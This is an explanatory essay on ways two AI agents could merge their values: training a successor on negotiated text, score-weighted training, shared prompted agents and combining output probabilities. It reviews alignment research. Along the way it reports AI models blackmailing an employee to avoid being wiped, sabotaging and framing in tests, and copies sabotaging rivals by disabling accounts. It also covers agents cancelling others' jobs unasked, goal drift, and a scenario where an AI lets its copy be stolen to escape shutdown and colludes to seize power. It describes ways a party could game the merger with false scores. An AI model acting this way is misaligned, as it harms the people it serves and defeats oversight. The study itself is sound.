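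A and B can write only so many examples, so the successor has to apply the text to situations that neither of them thought of. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Many models, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed him.

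In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out. They first used thousands of examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it. Training on these examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime). They then generated new examples with an instruction in the prompt that encouraged the AI to reason openly about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3%, although the AI did the right thing in both sets.

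The material that worked best looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. A model drafted each response and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this material lowered the rate to roughly 1%, as did about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

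Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't mention these test scenarios. Documents taught the model what the constitution contains better than conversations with the same information did. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

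Explanations seem to matter a great deal, which could cause a problem for a merger. A and B may both accept option 4 in the four-option case, but for different reasons. If the training examples explain the choice in A's terms, the successor may learn A's goals along with the choice. The explanation would have to be specific to neither parent, for instance that both value option 4 fairly highly and no other option satisfies their agreed shares as well.

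Anthropic's results may also depend heavily on the particular values involved. Human writing describes many people who refuse to blackmail anyone, and a model learns from those descriptions before it is trained on a constitution. Nothing similar exists for an agent that gives 55% weight to one warehouse manager's priorities and 45% to another's. Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. They also found that Claude misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had another name, and that models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A successor could likewise learn to describe the agreed compromise as another agent's values rather than its own.

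Survival through later training in that experiment also falls somewhat short of the durability that two parents need, because the reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the constitution. Parents would also want to know what happens when later training rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

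### One text, several readings

Developers also test how well models follow a specification in the cases it does cover. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses or topics in OpenAI's specification. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were mostly simple, everyday requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The percentages aren't weighted by how common or important each situation is, but they suggest that even a carefully trained successor would sometimes depart from its specification where the text plainly applied.

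The grader in these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models being tested. It read the whole specification along with the conversation. It graded more accurately when it also had a short note on what compliance meant in that conversation, even though the specification should in principle have been enough. A and B would probably need similar notes for every clause that mattered to them, and would have to agree on those too.

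In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems more deliberately. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values, producing more than 410,000 requests in total. One was for a short statement telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and a grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

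OpenAI had trained five of the twelve models to follow its specification. Even after removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 26,295 requests on which those five disagreed sharply, with at least two of them three or more points apart. On a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed the market. A and B could easily disagree in the same way.

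There is evidence that the wording of the specification was one cause, though it can't be the only one, because the requests were hard by design and the five models differed in size and training method. The researchers had three models check compliance, including one of the five. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where they disagreed sharply. The rules may leave no acceptable answer to a request when five quite different answers all break them.

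The graders' disagreements with each other are even more relevant to a merger. All three had the complete specification and judged the same responses, yet any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a standard measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of these disagreements came from different interpretations, not from oversights. In one case, parents asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote a detailed one. OpenAI's o3 approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that omitting two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. In another case, a model declined to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro thought a conscientious employee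 would also have refused, while Claude 4 Sonnet pointed to a clause that allows users to transform their own material. No grader was consistently the strictest, so A and B couldn't fix the problem by adjusting for one lenient grader.

### A clause that both parents accept

Suppose the text for the warehouse successor includes the clause "Ask the owners before doing anything that would be hard to undo." A and B agree to it at once. They add, as examples, that deleting the only copy of the customer records requires permission but moving a delivery from morning to afternoon doesn't.

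Some time after the handover, a buyer offers $40,000 for surplus stock and wants an answer within the hour. The owners are asleep. The successor could probably buy similar stock next month for $42,000. A would have called the sale easy to undo, at a cost of $2,000, and accepted the offer. B would have called it hard to undo, because nobody can count on finding the same stock again, and let the offer lapse.

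The clause and the examples fit both readings. More examples of deleted records and rescheduled deliveries wouldn't help, because A and B would agree on all of them. When the offer arrives, the successor's response will depend on habits it picked up elsewhere. This favors whichever parent supplied the starting model or wrote most of the examples, even if both negotiated every word in good faith.

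A and B could have found the problem earlier by separately grading the same draft responses and comparing their grades. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between graders to find the clauses that need better definitions or more examples. A and B might then have agreed that an action is hard to undo if reversing it would cost more than $1,000. Under that rule, the successor would have to ask before selling the stock, and A might demand something in return.

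OpenAI says its specification should make disagreements explicit instead of hiding them behind pleasant wording. Two negotiators, however, may prefer the pleasant wording, because it lets them agree while each expects the successor to interpret that wording their way.

Even a carefully written specification will be ambiguous in places. OpenAI compares its own to a written constitution, which needs case law for unforeseen situations, and revises the text as problems appear. After a merger, there may be nobody left to interpret or revise the specification. A and B could keep copies of themselves to rule on disputed cases, but then they would have to go on negotiating, which the merger was meant to end.

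### Training on scores instead of a text

Parents can avoid arguments about wording by doing without a text. In this variant the successor tries out responses during training, both parents score each one, and the training rewards the weighted sum. If A gives response *y* in situation *x* a score of *s*A(*x*, *y*), B gives it *s*B(*x*, *y*), and A's share is *w*, the reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *s*A(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *w*) · *s*B(*x*, *y*)

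Here the parents apply Dai's weighted average to the scores that train the successor. The successor doesn't need to contain a utility function, and neither do the parents, as long as each parent can judge a response it is shown.

In the four-option case, suppose the parents have equal shares and an untrained successor picks each option a quarter of the time. Options 1, 2 and 3 each get a reward of 0 and option 4 gets 0.5, so the average reward is 0.125. A common training method makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. Only option 4 is above the average, so each round of training moves the successor toward option 4 until the successor picks little else.

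Training on the parents' choices would fail here. If half of the examples showed what A would choose and half what B would choose, the successor would learn to pick option 1 half the time and option 2 half the time, which is worth 0 to each parent. Option 4 would never appear in the examples, because neither parent would choose it alone. The same thing happens if each grader marks only its favourite, so the parents have to report how much they like each option.

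The successor also has to try option 4 before it can be rewarded for choosing it. If it picks option 4 only 1% of the time at first and tries eight responses in each round, about 92% of rounds will not include option 4. Every response in those rounds scores 0, so the successor learns nothing from them. Real compromises are often plans that neither side would have thought of, so a few written suggestions could help even when most of the training relies on scores.

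The result also depends on whether the scores reflect the parents' goals. If A misjudged option 4 and scored it below −0.5, the option's average score would be negative and training would drive the successor away from it. Such mistakes are most likely in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they used a preference model, which scores responses for training, to choose which of their examples to keep. Those examples worked worse than ones chosen by a model with explicit instructions, and the researchers think the preference model judged behaviour poorly in that setting. Training also tends to find and exploit a scorer's mistakes, much as an open-ended search would.

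A parent might also give false scores on purpose. Suppose A's share is 0.55 and B is honest:

| Weighted score | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A multiplies all its scores by ten | 5.05 | −5.05 | 0 | 2.98 |
| A scores option 4 as −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.33 |

Either lie makes option 1 win, so A gets 1 instead of 0.5 and B gets −1. Requiring all scores to be between −1 and 1 would prevent the exaggeration but not the false score for option 4. If the shares were exactly equal, the false score would leave options 1, 2 and 3 tied at 0, and A would gain nothing. Whether a parent gains by lying therefore depends on details that the parents may not know when they set up the training.

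A and B could each hand over a fixed copy of its scoring model before learning which situations the training will use. This would make it harder to tailor the scores. They could also compare the scores with past decisions. If A has often accepted middling compromises in its own business, a score of −1 for option 4 should look suspicious.

In Dai's case of the paperclips and staples, the AI with the worse chance would refuse a merger based on a weighted sum of scores. A written specification lets A and B avoid this problem, because they could include a coin toss for conflicts of that kind and use the scores for everything else.

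### Teaching models to negotiate

All of this assumes two models can reach a good agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to reach such agreements. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. They also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one focused on minimising costs and one on maximising quality.

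In each negotiation, the model being trained took one persona and a frozen copy of it took the other. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a concrete plan, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed. If they had, the model being trained wrote a summary of the plan, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 5. A negotiation that ended without agreement scored 0. The training adjusted what the model said during the discussion, not how it wrote the summary.

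The share of negotiations that reached agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On 100 new dilemmas with new personas, a separate judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 63% of clear decisions. For comparison, the researchers had trained another copy toward the same general objective without negotiation. That copy was worse than the original at resolving conflicts, often offering worthy but impractical plans, and the model trained through negotiation beat it 73% of the time. The researchers didn't test the parts of the method separately, so the dilemmas themselves may explain some of the improvement.

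The score rewarded plans for promoting "collective agency", a broad ideal made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It didn't measure how much of its goal each persona had obtained, which is what parents would care about most. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona's goal is to protect confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client toward a voluntary confession to the authorities. The judge ranked this above the original model's plan, but it satisfies the second persona only if the client agrees to confess.

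Scoring every failed negotiation as 0 also trains the negotiators to treat any deal as at least as good as none, but sometimes the parents should refuse to merge. In Dai's example of the safe, both AIs expected to do better by staying separate, and negotiators trained this way might well have merged them anyway.

Role-played values are a fair substitute for trained ones in some respects. In the steering experiments with Gemma, the same direction in the network tracked both the model's own preferences and those of an assigned persona, so role-played and trained preferences may rely on many of the same mechanisms. But the negotiators in this experiment were copies of one model, with the same knowledge and habits of speech, and both were instructed to promote collective agency and take the other's goal into account. Each persona's goal could be described briefly, whereas a trained model may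 be unable to describe its own goals correctly. A persona also loses nothing by conceding, because it disappears when the conversation ends. A closer test would fine-tune two models toward opposed values, have them negotiate a text, and train a third model on it. The original two could then score the third model's decisions in situations the text doesn't mention.

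## Handing decisions to a shared agent prompted by both sides

Two parents that have agreed on a text can put it in the prompt of an existing model and let that model decide for both of them, instead of training a successor on the text. The compromise exists only in the prompt, so the weights of the shared agent and the parents don't change. Both parents keep running, and either can withdraw by taking back what it handed over.

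Prompting a shared agent takes far fewer resources than training, and the parents can amend the prompt whenever they both agree to. In the warehouse case, the dispute about surplus stock came up after the handover, when there might be nobody left to explain what "hard to undo" meant. Parents who delegate can still explain it. But they remain two agents with different goals, and each may leave the arrangement once it expects to do better alone.

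### Whether delegation is a value merger

If somebody deleted the prompt, the shared agent would go back to being a general-purpose assistant, with no particular reason to weigh A's speed against B's losses. A successor trained on the agreed text would still follow the compromise, because the compromise is in its weights.

Something similar happens by accident. An agent on a long job builds up more text than its model can take in at once, so the software that runs it periodically replaces the older text with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule early in a job, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule while the original wording was still in its text, but after one round of summarising, the models broke the rules 30% of the time. In 81 of these cases, Chen checked whether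 the summary had kept the rule. The models never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of those it had dropped.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that a company had made up, like the email ban, but by only 6 points for norms that models usually learn in training, such as not deleting a live database. A compromise between two warehouse managers is more like the email ban, because no developer trains models to give one manager's priorities 55% of the weight.

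The accident is easy to prevent. When Chen put the rule in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software left untouched, summarising made no difference. A and B would have to insist that their text go there too. They would still have to trust whoever runs the computer not to delete it on purpose.

Suppose the prompt is intact but a case comes up that it doesn't cover. A neighbouring warehouse burns down, and its owner asks to store some goods for a week without paying. The agreed text covers profits, delivery times and losses, but not favours. The shared agent will answer according to what its developer taught it about helping people, and neither A nor B had any say in that. A trained successor would also face cases its training on the compromise didn't cover, and would fall back on habits learned elsewhere. It might have picked up a more general sense of the compromise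 in training, but a prompt can include reasons as well as rules, and a capable model can reason from them. So the two routes differ less in this case than when the prompt is deleted.

Delegation therefore merges the parents' decisions more than their values. Similarly, when a trustee manages two families' money under one deed, the trustee's own tastes don't become a blend of the families' tastes. Merging decisions may be all the parents need. If role-played preferences work much like trained ones, as the steering experiments with Gemma suggest, the compromise may also shape the agent's preferences fairly deeply while the prompt is in place. Delegation thus seems to be a value merger that lasts only as long as the prompt.

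### The terms A and B would have to settle

Changing a successor's goals requires further training, but anyone with the password can change a prompt. If A alone has the password, A controls the shared agent. If both sides must approve every change, an outdated clause will stay in force as long as it benefits one of them. A and B could make each clause expire after a year unless both renew it, which would give some leverage to the side that the clause disadvantages.

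They also have to decide what happens when they disagree about a decision. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, starts from the observation that independent owners have nobody who can settle any conflict by decree, as a single owner can. They need to reach agreement each time, follow a rule they chose beforehand, or go to an arbiter they both accept. An offer that expires within the hour may leave no time for talks. A rule of doing nothing until both agree would let B win every dispute like the one over the $40,000 offer, which B wanted to let lapse.

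It also matters how much the agent controls. If it runs only a joint advertising budget, A and B can go on ruining each other with price cuts. If it runs both businesses, either one can do serious damage by leaving. The week before the holiday rush, B could threaten to pull out unless it gets a bigger share. A long notice period would weaken the threat. But the harder it is to withdraw, the closer A and B come to the one-way handover that Dai described, and the more proof they'll want beforehand that the agent will follow the text.

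Finally, A and B have to choose a model for the shared agent. B would object to a copy of A for the same reason it would object to a successor that started as a copy of A. A model from a third company seems like the obvious choice.

### Why a third party's model isn't automatically neutral

The third company has no stake in the warehouses, but its model still has dispositions from training that can favour one parent. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, measured this with three coding agents. An instruction in the system prompt favoured one value over another, for example by telling the agent to reuse a stored login for speed instead of checking it again. The agent then worked through twelve tasks. In some runs, the researchers planted comments in the code in favour of the opposite value.

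When GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency but comments argued for security, it broke the instruction more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. It showed no such drift when the researchers swapped the two values. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped following an instruction to keep user data complete when comments appealed to privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency and sometimes broke its instruction to protect privacy.

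The models were small, and all three pairs of values involved security or privacy, so the results may not extend to every kind of disagreement. They are still worrying for A, because B's wish to avoid losses sounds much more like the caution that developers train into their models than A's wish for speed does. If customers or suppliers keep complaining about rushed work, the shared agent may keep following B's clauses after it has stopped following A's, even though the prompt gives them equal standing. Another company's model might be biased towards A instead.

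The choice of model is therefore part of the bargain. A and B could copy the design used by Saebo and colleagues and test each candidate model with an agreed clause and its opposite, under pressure from both directions. If every candidate leans toward B, they could compensate by writing a larger share for A into the prompt, if the model responds to such numbers.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

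Whether a shared agent is worth the trouble depends on how well A and B would do without one. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
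- Four programmers each want a fix included in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them has a special request.

The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. In the first two rows, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. In the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing out.

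| Setting | Separate agents, Opus 5 | One agent, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 | One agent, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often. The agents sharing a computing budget scored only 7% and 2% when they could not exchange messages. Messages helped little in the clinic, where the agents could read shared notes about patients, and Opus 5 teams there did better without messages.

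Much of the trouble was mundane. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, roughly four to seven times per run. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in view at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time.

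A shared agent avoids most of this because it sees every request before it acts. A and B would probably gain this advantage from delegation too. But the users in these experiments were not rival AIs. Their requests competed only mildly, and Paliskara and colleagues chose cases where useful compromises existed. No user exaggerated the importance of a job to get more of the budget, or threatened to leave. The researchers also decided what each job was worth, whereas A and B would have to bargain over that.

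Another limitation is that the scores mostly measure how well the group did as a whole, so a shared agent could score highly by finishing all of A's valuable jobs and none of B's. Before agreeing to a shared agent, B would want to know how evenly it spreads the results. Paliskara and colleagues measured this in the four-user budget scenarios, where Opus 5 spread them more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models.

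Better procedures also let the separate agents catch up. In the clinic, three added instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3% and the Sonnet 5 team from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams then scored higher than the single agent, which had not received the same instructions. In the computing task, teams of every size did better with a leader that had no jobs of its own, even when the leader could only give advice. Instead of handing all their decisions to a shared agent, A and B could therefore each keep running their own business and have the agent only advise them on where their plans conflict.

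Agents with incompatible goals behave much worse. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or writing scripts that kept shutting down their work. Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

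In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner keep the program. As in delegation, each agent gave up control to a procedure it had accepted, and the losers did concede. But the agent that was assigned Rust had proposed measures that looked neutral and would probably favour Rust. A could do the same to B by proposing a shared agent "with the best record of finishing tasks on time".

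### Taking instructions from two parties

Developers have mostly trained language models to serve one user. The usual chat format has a single user role, so messages from A and B would both arrive under it, with labels saying who wrote what. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a related gap in work on agents that make phone calls or negotiate for someone, and that have to stay loyal to that person while the other party flatters them or invents a deadline. A shared agent could face the same tactics from both parties it serves.

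*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several people. In one test, a model received instructions from colleagues of different rank and had to decide which to follow, then carry those out. Nearly all the models did worse when the instructions conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 86% to 62%. Stronger models lost less accuracy, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 94% to 87%.

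Spelling out who had priority did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers gave four models a verified list of the users' roles and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by about 7 points for one model, fell by about 6 for another, and didn't clearly change for the other two. In another test, they gave junior staff the most authority and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models coped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost 7 points, which suggests that it was partly going by job titles. A shared agent might similarly defer to A if A runs the bigger company, even if the prompt says that both sides have equal standing.

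Keeping track of separate people is itself difficult for models. The best model at scheduling a meeting, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80% of cases. When four other models were given the same calendars and constraints but one organiser spoke for everyone, their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. A and B could therefore settle routine matters between themselves and send the shared agent one joint message.

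They would also have to trust the agent with secrets, since it can't find good compromises without knowing each side's costs and plans. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for protecting confidential information in the first round of a conversation and 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it scored only about 60 for helping people who were entitled to the information. A leak matters more under delegation than after a full merger, because A and B still exist and may compete again.

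### Keeping to the prompt over a long job

A shared agent might run two warehouses for years, so A and B would care about its later decisions as well as its first. Over time, an agent may depart from its assigned goal, a tendency researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this over histories of more than 100,000 tokens and found that all the agents tested drifted to some extent.

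In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same stock-trading simulation. The system prompt told an agent to maximise profit for an investment fund, while emails and news reports pushed it towards reducing emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

The result changed when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Given the same prompt, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal, and GPT-5 mini did so consistently only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a second simulation, where agents ranked hospital patients by priority, most models recovered well after a takeover.

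A shared agent's owners will want to replace its model occasionally, and the new model will probably read the old records. If the old model had been favouring B, the new one might treat that as normal and keep doing it. A parent could also exploit this by feeding the agent a history of decisions that favoured that parent.

Amending the prompt may also not work as well as A and B hope. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make the goal cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. These models are all from 2025, and later ones may do better. Until A and B had tested that, it would be safer to restart the agent after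 every amendment, giving it only the facts it needs from the old records.

### How precisely a prompt can set a trade-off

Yang and colleagues describe a shared agent's task in nearly the same terms as Dai's merger. Among the actions that the rules allow, the agent should choose the one with the highest weighted sum of the users' gains. But they test only simple cases, such as one user always outranking another or all users counting equally, and leave other weights to future work. No one seems to have directly tested yet whether a prompt can make an agent keep to a weighting such as 55 to 45.

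The closest evidence isn't encouraging. Models in the medical-diagnosis experiments often adjusted too little or too much when told how seriously to treat each mistake. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal halfway through, the agent almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. Their prompts asked for one goal at a time, so this doesn't show that a model would fail to follow a mixture if asked to. But it raises the possibility that a shared agent under pressure would end up serving only one parent, rather than shifting slightly, say from 55% to 52%.

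Small errors in the weights can change decisions. Suppose the prompt gives A a weight of 0.55 and B a weight of 0.45, and a rush order would gain A 10 units and cost B 11. The weighted sum is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 11 = 0.55, so the agent should accept the order. An agent that treats 55% as "about half" and weights both sides equally would get −0.5 and refuse.

A and B could measure the share that the agent actually applies. They would offer it a series of orders with the same gain *G* for A and a steadily larger loss for B, and note the loss *L* at which it starts to refuse. At that point the two sides of the sum cancel out, so A's effective share is

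*w* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 10, an agent that follows the prompt should switch at a loss of about 12.2, and one that splits everything evenly should switch at 10. The parents would need to repeat the test with different wording and kinds of decisions, since fitted preferences often change with both.

The test works only because it gives the agent the gains and losses as numbers. In a real case, the agent would have to estimate them from invoices and emails, and if it estimated B's loss at 13 instead of 11, it would refuse the order even with exactly the right weights. A and B could supply the estimates themselves and let an ordinary program do the sum. The arithmetic would then be exact, but either could exaggerate, and both would have to take part in every decision they had meant to delegate.

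### Two AIs in one organisation

The later AI Futures Project scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes an arrangement that looks like a merger but works quite differently. In October 2027, the American AI Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, secretly agrees to cooperate with the copy. They form a body of hundreds of thousands of running copies of both AIs, spread throughout the Chinese company's work, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger.

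No prompt or training gives these copies a common goal. Each AI would prefer to cooperate for now and seize power alone later. They cooperate because neither can manage without the other. The company freezes its copies of Agent-4 within weeks, and the two AIs keep working together from separate places, still with their own aims. When they later divide up the universe, Deep-1's upgraded version, Deep-2, gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and a stronger political position. If they had merged their values, they would have had no reason to divide it.

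Mutual dependence is no longer enough once a third AI, Elara-3, joins the bargaining, because Elara-3 could soon become powerful enough to defeat the other two. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce their treaty, and the author compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't steal from them. Consensus-1 is more durable than a shared agent with a prompt because the AIs try to build the treaty into its goals, though they aren't entirely sure they have succeeded. But its job is narrower than that of the agent A and B need, because it keeps each AI to its own part of space and never has to decide whether one AI's gain is worth another's loss.

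## Combining the outputs of two models

A and B could also keep both of their models running and produce every response jointly. A short program can combine the two models' probabilities for each response and sample a response from the result. Nobody has to write a specification or train a successor. If A's and B's training met certain conditions, the program combines their goals exactly, in any proportion they agree on, even if nobody knows what the goals are.

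The exact method of combining the two models multiplies their probabilities. Averaging them is simplest, but it amounts to tossing a coin to decide which parent model responds.

### Why multiplying probabilities adds rewards

Developers who train a model on rewards often add a penalty for straying from the model they started with, which makes it harder for the model to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of response *y*, *p*(*y*) the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training then tries to maximise the average, over the trained model's responses, of

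*r*(*y*) − β · log[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy takes the starting model and makes each response more likely the higher its reward.

Suppose A and B both reached this optimum, from the same starting model and with the same β. If A's share is *w*, raise A's probabilities to the power *w* and B's to the power 1 − *w*, then multiply them. The powers of *p*₀ combine to give *p*₀ again, and the exponents add:

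*p*A(*y*)ʷ · *p*B(*y*)¹⁻ʷ ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · exp([*w* · *r*A(*y*) + (1 − *w*) · *r*B(*y*)]/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is a weighted geometric mean of the parents' probabilities, and the right side is the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved this result for KL divergence and a family of similar penalties. It gives the parents Dai's weighted average, with rewards in place of utility functions.

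This may seem odd, since a model doesn't store its reward as a goal. But solving the formula for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β · log[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)] + a constant

so anyone who can run both the trained model and its starting model can work out the reward from their probabilities.

Training rarely reaches the optimum. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that the last formula still gives a reward for which the model's actual policy is optimal. Multiplying the probabilities of imperfectly trained parents therefore combines the rewards implied by their behaviour, which may differ from those their developers used. This is probably an advantage, because the merger is meant to preserve the goals the parents act on.

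### The four-option case again

Suppose the starting model picks each of the four options equally often and β is 0.25. A's probabilities are then proportional to exp(4), exp(−4), exp(0) and exp(2), and B's are the mirror image.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.867 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Plain average | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
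| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 |

For option 1, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.867 × 0.0003, or about 0.016. Options 2 and 3 also come to 0.016, and option 4 comes to 0.117. Rescaling these four numbers to add up to 1 gives the last row. That policy has an expected value of 0.36 for each parent, compared with 0.06 for the plain average.

The merged policy picks option 4 71% of the time, although neither parent picks it more than 12% of the time. It would pick option 4 more often if it didn't inherit the penalty for diverging from the starting model. With β at 0.1, each parent would pick option 4 less than 1% of the time, and the merged policy would pick it 98% of the time.

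If the parents' values of β differ, the one with the weaker penalty gets extra influence. If β were 0.0625 for A and 0.25 for B, A's rewards would count four times as much as B's. A combination meant to be equal would then pick option 1 in 73% of cases, which is worth 0.86 to A and −0.60 to B. A could arrange this deliberately by training itself with a weaker penalty before the merger, much as it could exaggerate its scores when the parents train a successor.

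### Parents that only ever pick their favourite

Lowering β makes each parent choose its top option more often, but it also shrinks the probabilities that show both parents rate option 4 highly. With no penalty, that evidence disappears because A always picks option 1 and B always picks option 2, so the geometric mean of their probabilities is zero for every option.

Shi and colleagues use the same payoffs to show that no rule based only on the parents' policies can reliably find the best compromise. A second pair of parents could have the values of options 3 and 4 swapped, making option 3 the good compromise, and still always pick options 1 and 2. Because both pairs have the same policies, the rule must give them the same answer, which can't be the best compromise for both. Splitting its choices evenly between options 3 and 4 would be worth 0.25 to every parent. But the policies don't show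 whether either option is acceptable, because parents who disliked both could have the same policies.

The general theorem applies when the training penalty lets the best policy reduce a response's probability to zero. In that case, for any rule that uses only the starting model, the parents' policies and the agreed shares, there are rewards on which it does worse than some other policy by an arbitrarily large margin. KL divergence avoids the problem because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the next-best responses always keep some probability.

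Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities may be a poor guide to a model's preferences. Hamidieh and colleagues note that developers may use no KL penalty in practice. After long training without one, a parent model might give its top response 99.99% of the time, and the remaining 0.01% might reflect the starting model's tendencies more than the parent's second choice. Such parents would have to supply something besides their policies, such as scores for their lower-ranked responses.

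### Running two models as one

The method of Shi and colleagues combines the parents' probabilities one token at a time, so the parents must share a vocabulary. They can differ in size, which weight averaging doesn't allow, but the exact result still assumes a common starting model. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) cites later work that combines models with different vocabularies.

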